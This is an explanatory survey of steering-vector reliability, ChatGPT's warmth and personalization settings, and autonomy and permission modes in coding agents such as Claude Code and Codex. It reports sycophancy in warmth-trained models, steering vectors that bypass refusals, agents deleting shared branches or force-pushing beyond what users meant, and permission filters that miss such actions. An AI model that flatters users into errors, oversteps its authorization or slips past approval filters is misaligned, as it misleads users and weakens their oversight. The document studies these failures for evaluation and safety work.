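Even for a general trait, the effect of a given steering strength depends on the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as one who believes life has no meaning, and steered the model toward that persona. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character.

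The effects of the examples and the steering added up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the model answers in character and the chance that it doesn't. A formula based on this predicted the model's probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 1% to 7%, but it raises a probability of 50% to 88%. The same small change in steering strength may therefore have no visible effect in one conversation and change the model's behavior abruptly in another.

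The strength a vector needs can also change when a model works as an agent instead of in chat. Pinto tested vectors that induce or bypass refusals in both settings and estimated the strength needed for half of the full effect. Gemma 3 12B needed 38% less strength as an agent than in chat, Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference. Pinto tried to predict the shift for new models and failed, so a developer would have to measure the strength needed in each setting.

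For some inputs, raising the strength moves the model's behavior in the wrong direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results for each question. On several sets, almost half of the lines sloped the wrong way. Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labeled A and others when it was labeled B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data.

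In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a vector shifts the log-odds between two answers by the same amount in every context, so it can't favor one answer on some questions and the other on the rest. The reversals therefore depart from the theory more seriously than a messy curve at an early layer does.

Later work confirmed the problem and partly explained it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, around half of the samples moved the wrong way on the six least steerable sets of questions. Some vectors had a negative average effect on those sets. Changing the style of the prompts used to make the vectors didn't help much.

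*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined the training examples for 36 behaviors to find out why steering is unreliable. Each pair of examples, one with the behavior and one without, gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The vector worked more reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions. When they were scattered, the average matched many of them poorly. Steering also worked better when the activations with the behavior were well separated from those without it along the vector.

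*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation also track how well steering works in several families of models. A developer could use them to drop unpromising traits before building a dial. But they describe a trait as a whole and don't identify the inputs on which a higher setting will give less of the trait.

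## Tone and personalization settings in chatbots

ChatGPT's settings include one called Warmth, which has three positions (More, Default and Less). Most people who want a different tone from a chatbot see settings like this rather than a steering strength. OpenAI added Warmth in December 2025, along with similar settings for enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, and calls the four settings Characteristics. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links them to complaints OpenAI received when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and sounded less friendly. As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page still lists the same four settings and three positions.

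Several other settings affect the tone. Users can pick a base style, or personality, such as Professional, Friendly or Cynical, write custom instructions, and let ChatGPT remember details from earlier chats. According to OpenAI, a saved memory that asks for serious, professional replies may override or weaken the chosen personality, and instructions given during a chat can do the same. A personality also doesn't apply to everything ChatGPT writes. For example, a request for Python code should still produce ordinary code when Friendly is selected.

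OpenAI states only that the Characteristics work alongside these other settings, so a user who picks Cynical and turns warmth up can't know in advance which will affect the reply more. A reporter who tried this combination for TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* got a reply with mockery of Christmas shoppers followed by advice to be gentler with yourself.

OpenAI's help pages don't explain what the software does when a user picks More. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the settings likely work as an extension of custom instructions, which would make them text added to the prompt. But at least one of ChatGPT's personalities also involved training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the Nerdy personality, which the company retired in March 2026, combined a system prompt with reinforcement learning that rewarded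 playful, nerdy replies.

That reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. Although the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A tester who compared Nerdy with Default would have underestimated this side effect, because training for Nerdy had also changed Default.

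OpenAI also changes the default on purpose. In June 2026, it made GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, more conversational (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*). More and Less are relative to Default, so the same setting may produce a different tone after an update.

### Testing OpenAI's promises

OpenAI says that ChatGPT will try to follow the chosen style and that its capabilities will stay the same. It also says that replies should be as long and complete as before when users choose less warmth or less enthusiasm.

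To test the first promise, a tester would compare the three positions in new chats with memory off and no custom instructions. New chats matter because, according to OpenAI, a new personality also applies to existing chats, while changed custom instructions affect only future ones. A program can count emoji, headers and lists, but people or a judge model would have to rate warmth.

OpenAI's help page has sample replies but no measurements. TechRadar's reporter used the settings for a weekend and concluded that they work as described, but the article shows single replies, and the reporter changed several settings at once. ChatGPT still called being organized for Christmas "a small victory worth enjoying" with a Professional style and warmth and enthusiasm turned down.

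The sample replies on OpenAI's help page also show why completeness needs its own test. At a fixed length, encouragement takes up space that advice could fill. The "more warmth" and "less warmth" replies to a request for interview tips both have 26 words, but the warmer one starts with encouragement and gives only three tips. The cooler one gives five, including researching the company and confirming logistics. The two replies for enthusiasm have 31 words each, and again the more enthusiastic one gives three tips and the other gives five. These replies are illustrations, not test results.

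The promise about capabilities is hard to test because a model can give the right answer in one context and not in another. It may answer exam questions about the Earth's shape correctly, yet agree with an unhappy user who thinks the Earth is flat. A test should therefore include several versions of each factual question, including some in which the user states a false belief or mentions their feelings.

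The test also has to be large to detect a small difference. Suppose the error rate is 10% at Less and 12% at More. A tester who used different questions at each position would need about 3,800 questions per position for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A paired test, which uses the same questions at both positions, would usually need fewer.

### Training a model to be warm

OpenAI has already had trouble changing ChatGPT's tone without changing what it tells users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes how the company withdrew a 2025 update meant to improve the model's default personality because the replies had become too flattering or agreeable. This fault is usually called sycophancy, and it includes agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

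Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth itself causes these problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Qwen model and a Mistral model. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

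The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of the four task averages. When users stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals.

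Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that checked only those tests could miss that users were getting more wrong answers.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, but were consistently lower than the warm models'. The earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models. Its title was also more definite than the final paper's, which says that warmth "can" reduce accuracy.

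Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three of the question sets Ibrahim and colleagues used, covering general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine.

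| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 54 | 58 |

Training on the original replies lowered test performance about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

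This seems to contradict the cold control, but Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models. Small models may lose more from extra training, which would fit the smaller Llama's drop on the knowledge test. The reply shows that training data can reduce accuracy without any added warmth, but it doesn't explain why larger models got worse with warm replies and not with cold ones.

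A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some evidence against warmth. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and this time warm replies had little effect on general knowledge or misconceptions. But scores on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. When the tone varied by subject, with warm replies only for emotional support, the scores were 42%, 51% and 62%, respectively. Uniform warmth therefore did worse than varied tone in all three models, but the experiment had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so the effect of training itself is unknown.

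### Asking for warmth in a prompt

These training results may not apply to a menu setting. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every reply, and it may also teach the model unrelated habits from the training conversations. A line in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect varies with the model and the other instructions. But if OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Characteristics settings, as it did with Nerdy, tests of ordinary prompts may miss some side effects.

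Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into the system prompts of three models. This lowered accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning did. But when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama model.

Shi and colleagues came closer to testing a dial. They wrote four system prompts, from a minimal one that asked for direct answers without emotional language to an extreme one that put emotional connection first. For GPT-4o-mini, at least, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell with each step up in warmth, from 91.5% to 84.6% overall.

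The results were different for Llama 3.1 8B. With the warmth prompt from the earlier study, its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, while its medical reasoning score fell from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the detailed prompt helped Llama structure its reasoning in mathematics. If so, the prompt's detail would explain the gain without any effect of warmth. Testing this would require an equally detailed neutral prompt.

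GPT-4o-mini avoided most of the loss when the prompt asked for warmth only on emotional content and for directness on factual questions. Its mathematics score stayed within 1.1 points of its score with the minimal prompt, and its general-knowledge score was the best of any prompt. A warmth setting could work the same way, but a user who picked More would then see little difference in many replies.

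The opposite adjustment, telling a model to put accuracy first, can also cause problems. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. The models tended to give in under pressure, but when instructed to put accuracy first, they overcorrected and became cold or dismissive.

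Scoring sympathy and sycophancy separately matters for a warmth dial, because a judge that treats all sympathy as sycophancy would make the setting look harmful whenever it made the model more sympathetic. The failure rates probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary chats, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the one it failed.

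### What "more personalized" could mean

A personalization dial could give the model more information about the user, make it use the same information more often, or let that information affect the substance of an answer as well as its tone. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Adding a source gives the model more information to use, but it doesn't set how much a reply adapts to the user.

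A tester could measure personalization by asking a chatbot the same question for two users with different stored details. If the chatbot is personalizing its replies, they should differ more than two replies to the same user do. As the personalization setting rises, this extra difference should grow for a question about dinner recipes but stay at zero for one about the boiling point of water.

Only some personal information should change a model's factual judgments. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a user who leads a team suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Records showing that the colleague was overloaded are relevant evidence, but the model should not accept the accusation just because the user is senior. A dial that gave all user information more influence would make both warranted and unwarranted changes in judgment more likely.

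Ibrahim and colleagues varied such information directly by adding a personal statement to each question. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than those of the originals.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How important the answer is | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
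| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points when the question included neither a belief nor an emotion. False beliefs also raised error rates in the original models, which had no warmth training. Most other personal details made little difference to the gap, which suggests the type of information matters more than the amount.

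These statements were all in the user's current message. Stored memories may work differently, since a detail from an old chat can turn up where it isn't relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues cite PersistBench, a separate 2026 benchmark for sycophancy caused by stored memories.

### Feeling in control

Users may like a dial whether or not it is accurate. Mallavarapu and Gu (*DimSteer*, 2026) compared how 16 people experienced revising text with sliders and by typing instructions to the same model.

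DimSteer creates sliders for each request. It generates 30 responses to the user's prompt, records the model's activations for each, and finds up to three directions in which the activations vary most. A second model compares responses from the two ends of each direction and names the slider. For a message about a system crash, the names were Urgency, Formality and Directness. Moving a slider applies its direction as a steering vector, with strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Users can also name a slider of their own.

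Each participant revised five texts with each interface. With the sliders, the median effort rating fell from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale, and frustration fell from 5 to 2. The average task took 3.2 minutes instead of 5.7, even though the software needed about 15 seconds to apply a slider change. The median rating for success was 6 with both interfaces. All participants found the sliders' dimensions useful, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

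Although the sliders took less effort, they didn't clearly make participants feel more in control. Nine participants felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions, and they split evenly on which they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted. The study told participants to rely on the sliders, although the full program also accepts typed instructions, so it may have made the sliders feel more restrictive than they are.

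None of this measures how well the sliders controlled the text. Participants mostly agreed that the text changed as they expected, but were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described (median 4.5). In a pilot, Mallavarapu and Gu used a judge model to compare texts from the two ends of each slider. They didn't measure the named trait at intermediate positions, so their results can't show whether the steps in between were in order or evenly spaced.

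People can also get good results from a poorly calibrated slider, because they can see the text and keep adjusting. Participants made a median of 4.5 slider changes per task, and 13 of the 16 used a view that highlighted what had changed. A ChatGPT user who sets warmth only once doesn't get this feedback, so errors in the setting are harder to notice.

A study could separate the feeling of control from actual control by giving participants a target, such as a sample message with a certain formality, and measuring how close they get. It could also include a slider that does nothing, to test whether people who feel in control can tell it from a working one. DimSteer's participants wrote down what they wanted to change before each task, but the study didn't score the finished texts against those goals.

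## Autonomy settings for agents

A user who dislikes the tone of a reply can ask for another, but an agent may already have deleted files or sent messages by the time the user looks. Many agents therefore have a setting for how much they do on their own. "Autonomy" here can mean either permission, which is what the software around a model lets it do without a person's approval, or disposition, which is how readily the model goes ahead when nothing stops it.

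Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which they differed. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The table shows how the same task might go with each combination.

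| | Model tends to go ahead | Model tends to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Software requires approval | The agent issues the delete command, and the software holds it until the user decides | The agent asks which branches the user means, and the software still holds the command |
| Software allows everything | The shared branches are gone | The agent asks which branches the user means, then deletes them |

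Only the approval requirement guarantees that the agent will stop before running a command. But the approval prompt shows the user the command, while a question from the model would bring up the misunderstanding itself. A user who clicks "yes" out of habit will still lose the branches.

Products often change an agent's approval requirements and its tendency to act independently at the same time. Claude Code's auto mode removes most approval prompts, and according to Anthropic it also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. An output style called Proactive makes the model act more independently but leaves the approval prompts on. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember users' preferences, has an autonomy setting that combines an enforced stop with instructions on when to ask. If behavior changes between two levels of such a setting,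 a tester can't tell whether the stop or the instructions caused it.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels, each defined by the user's role, using the example of a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

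| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the research and asks the agent for summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, does part of the work and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments and requests changes, but can't edit the work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

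The order makes sense for people, because the user has less control at each level, but the agent's behavior need not follow the same order. Feng and colleagues describe level 2 as having the most back-and-forth communication, so the agent could ask more questions at level 2 than at level 1, then fewer at higher levels. The steps need not be equal either. Going from level 3 to level 4 may mean that the agent picks a report format and asks the user to confirm it, while going from level 4 to level 5 means that the user no longer approves anything.

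The levels are meant to be independent of capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separately rates what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and what an organization allows it to do, from A1 to A5. Capability sets the upper limit on permission. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the organization lowers the permission level until the risk is acceptable.

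The researchers give two examples from ExxonMobil, where they work. One agent finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts jobs to fill them. The researchers rate this agent C4 but allow it only A3, where a person supervises, because an unchecked job could corrupt other data. The other agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks but is only allowed to advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

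These examples illustrate decisions and don't test behavior. The permission scale also has an odd step at the bottom, where an A1 agent carries out small tasks when a person calls it but an A2 agent only gives advice. A count of the agent's actions could therefore fall as its allowed autonomy rises.

A developer can also write the five roles into a prompt. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) does this for a supply chain system. At level 4, the prompt lets the agent involve the user only in risky or pre-specified situations. No software enforces these instructions, so they can change only how the agent is inclined to act. A product can also have more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, puts ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" at levels 3 to 5, even when the same product offers both.

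### Approval modes in two coding agents

Claude Code has six permission modes:

| Mode | Runs without asking the user | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, read-only commands | The software asks |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The software asks |
| Plan | Research and writing a plan | Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan |
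| Auto | Edits in the working folder, and whatever a second model approves | The software blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | The software refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | |

The modes don't form a single scale. The agent asks almost no questions in either "don't ask" or "bypass permissions", but "don't ask" is one of the most restrictive modes and "bypass permissions" is the least restrictive. The keyboard shortcut for switching modes also goes from "accept edits" to "plan", which allows less.

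OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for access and approval, which Claude Code's modes combine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox mode limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. With a read-only sandbox and the policy "never", Codex can't edit anything and never asks. In the usual preset, it works freely inside the project folder and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Another option, Auto-review, sends those requests to a second model instead of the user.

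*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) shows how uneven the steps between such settings can be. Of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and rejected seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven, which left three interruptions instead of 720. Switching to full access would prevent only those three, but it would remove the sandbox and the review of all 720 actions.

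Users' own rules can make auto mode stricter than Manual mode, even though auto mode asks fewer questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules cover any Python command, which allows nearly anything. Manual mode runs such commands unchecked, but auto mode ignores the broadest rules and has the second model review the commands.

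Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but it means the prompts rarely change what the agent does.

Settings also vary with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

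The agent stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It sought approval before acting in 11% of its stops and offered the user a choice between approaches in 35%, so the total number of questions is a poor measure of whether an agent seeks permission.

### Acting alone except when it is risky

Auto mode and Auto-review are middle settings, in which the agent acts on its own unless something looks risky. They can work only as well as the agent or a filter recognizes risk.

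Anthropic compared its filter with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap between them and the filter is very large. The programmer Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behavior, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through the filter.

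The filter has more trouble with less obvious cases. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the filter missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the filter treated this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

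The filter works in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and on its own it missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second rechecks whatever the first flags, which cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Even if the filter blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter will catch it 83% of the time and also block about four harmless actions, so roughly five blocks in six will be mistakes. In auto mode, the agent usually tries again after a mistaken block instead of interrupting the user. The software returns to manual prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

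Without a filter, the agent has to recognize the risk itself. *SEAM* (2026) replayed runs of agents that use a computer through screenshots until the agent was about to submit something. It then either let the agent continue or first asked it whether to submit or stop. Asking first reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and harmless ones by less than 3.

The question reduced harmful submissions by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but made almost no difference when the agent had read the warning in an email several steps earlier. An instruction to "ask if it's risky" may therefore fail late in a long task, even if the agent would have recognized the risk at the beginning.

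### An experiment with three levels

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to a middle autonomy setting. Each of 450 participants had an agent speak for them in a group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. The other chat members were also software. Before the chat, participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the group to know.

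The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the participant had to approve or edit every message. With full autonomy, the agent sent everything itself and the participant could only watch. With risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent messages itself unless a second model detected possibly sensitive content, in which case the software held the message for approval. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all of the participant's information, only the part that wasn't sensitive, or none.

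Participants with the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy (by 0.79 points on the rating scale) and more trust (by 0.49 points) than those who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had less control. Privacy concern and trust didn't differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy. Giving the agent access to everything raised concern and lowered trust at all three levels of autonomy, but least with the risk-contingent agent.

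Trust therefore peaked in the middle of the dial. The dial is supposed to change who approves messages, so this isn't a fault, but it means a trust survey can't show whether the levels are in the right order.

The evidence that people also supervised better at the middle level is weaker. At that level, 68% correctly identified leaks, compared with 62% with no autonomy and 58% with full autonomy. With about 150 people at each level, the 6-point difference between the middle level and no autonomy could easily be due to chance.

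Across 2,250 messages, the detector raised only three false alarms but missed 61 leaks, about 16% of all leaks. People who experienced a miss reported less trust. The main results held when the researchers excluded everyone affected by a detector error.

### Do agents ask when they should?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which a model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labeled the right response for each scenario. The table shows how often four of the models differed from the majority label when judging a proposed action.

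| Model | Acted when the students would not | Held back when the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 26% |

The students often disagreed, and 70 of the 149 majority labels were decided by two-to-one votes, so these rates only partly reflect the models' mistakes. The models differed mostly in how often they acted without asking, and much less in how often they held back.

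In pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points, and whether other people would see the result had almost no effect. Some pairs also changed a second feature by accident, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a middle setting that relies on a model's own judgment of risk would probably protect against some risks much better than others.

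The models' judgments about actions also did not predict their behavior well. When Pochampally gave the models simulated tools and had them carry out the tasks, all ten stopped to ask less often than they had when judging. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

Explicit rules worked much better. Three of the models got a written policy that settled whether to act or ask, and they chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time, with cases for acting and cases for asking weighted equally. Agents told exactly when to ask therefore mostly do ask, at least in short tests like these. An instruction such as "Ask before deleting anything on the server" is likely to work better than "be careful".

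Asking frequent questions doesn't prove that an agent has good judgment. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) counts a question as unnecessary when the evidence already settles the matter. Some agents asked such questions, yet acted as often as usual when a tool cut off part of the evidence. Setting these agents to ask more often might only add unnecessary questions.

### Three measures for each level

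Evaluating an autonomy dial requires at least three measures: questions asked, consequential actions taken without approval, and needless interruptions. Here is an invented result for an agent with 100 steps to take, 80 that the user has already authorized and 20 that need approval.

| Level | Questions | Unapproved consequential actions (of 20) | Needless interruptions (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
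| Ask first | 95 | 1 | 76 |
| Ask when risky | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| Act alone | 3 | 18 | 1 |

Another agent might also ask 26 questions at the middle level, but only eight of them when it needed approval. It would take 12 consequential actions without approval instead of four, even though the number of questions would be the same. Requests for missing facts should be counted separately, as in Pochampally's test, because an agent can have all the facts and still lack permission.

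*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines two error rates for filters that correspond to the last two columns. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that a filter approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Using the same definitions for the agent and the filter would show what each one catches.

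The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as approval. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts "ok go ahead then" as approval of a procedure that the agent has just described, but does not count a question about how to do something. Timing also matters, because a single confirmation at the end comes too late to prevent anything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result.

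A tester can separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it is inclined to do by running the tasks in a simulated environment where every action appears to succeed, and recording what the agent attempts at each autonomy level. A second set of runs with the real approval rules would show how many of those attempts the software stops. Reasoning effort should stay the same in all runs, since it also changes what agents do.

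Simulated users who always answer sensibly would make the "ask first" level look better than it is. Some runs therefore need real people and a few commands that those people ought to refuse, as in Anthropic's study, where most testers approved the dangerous command.
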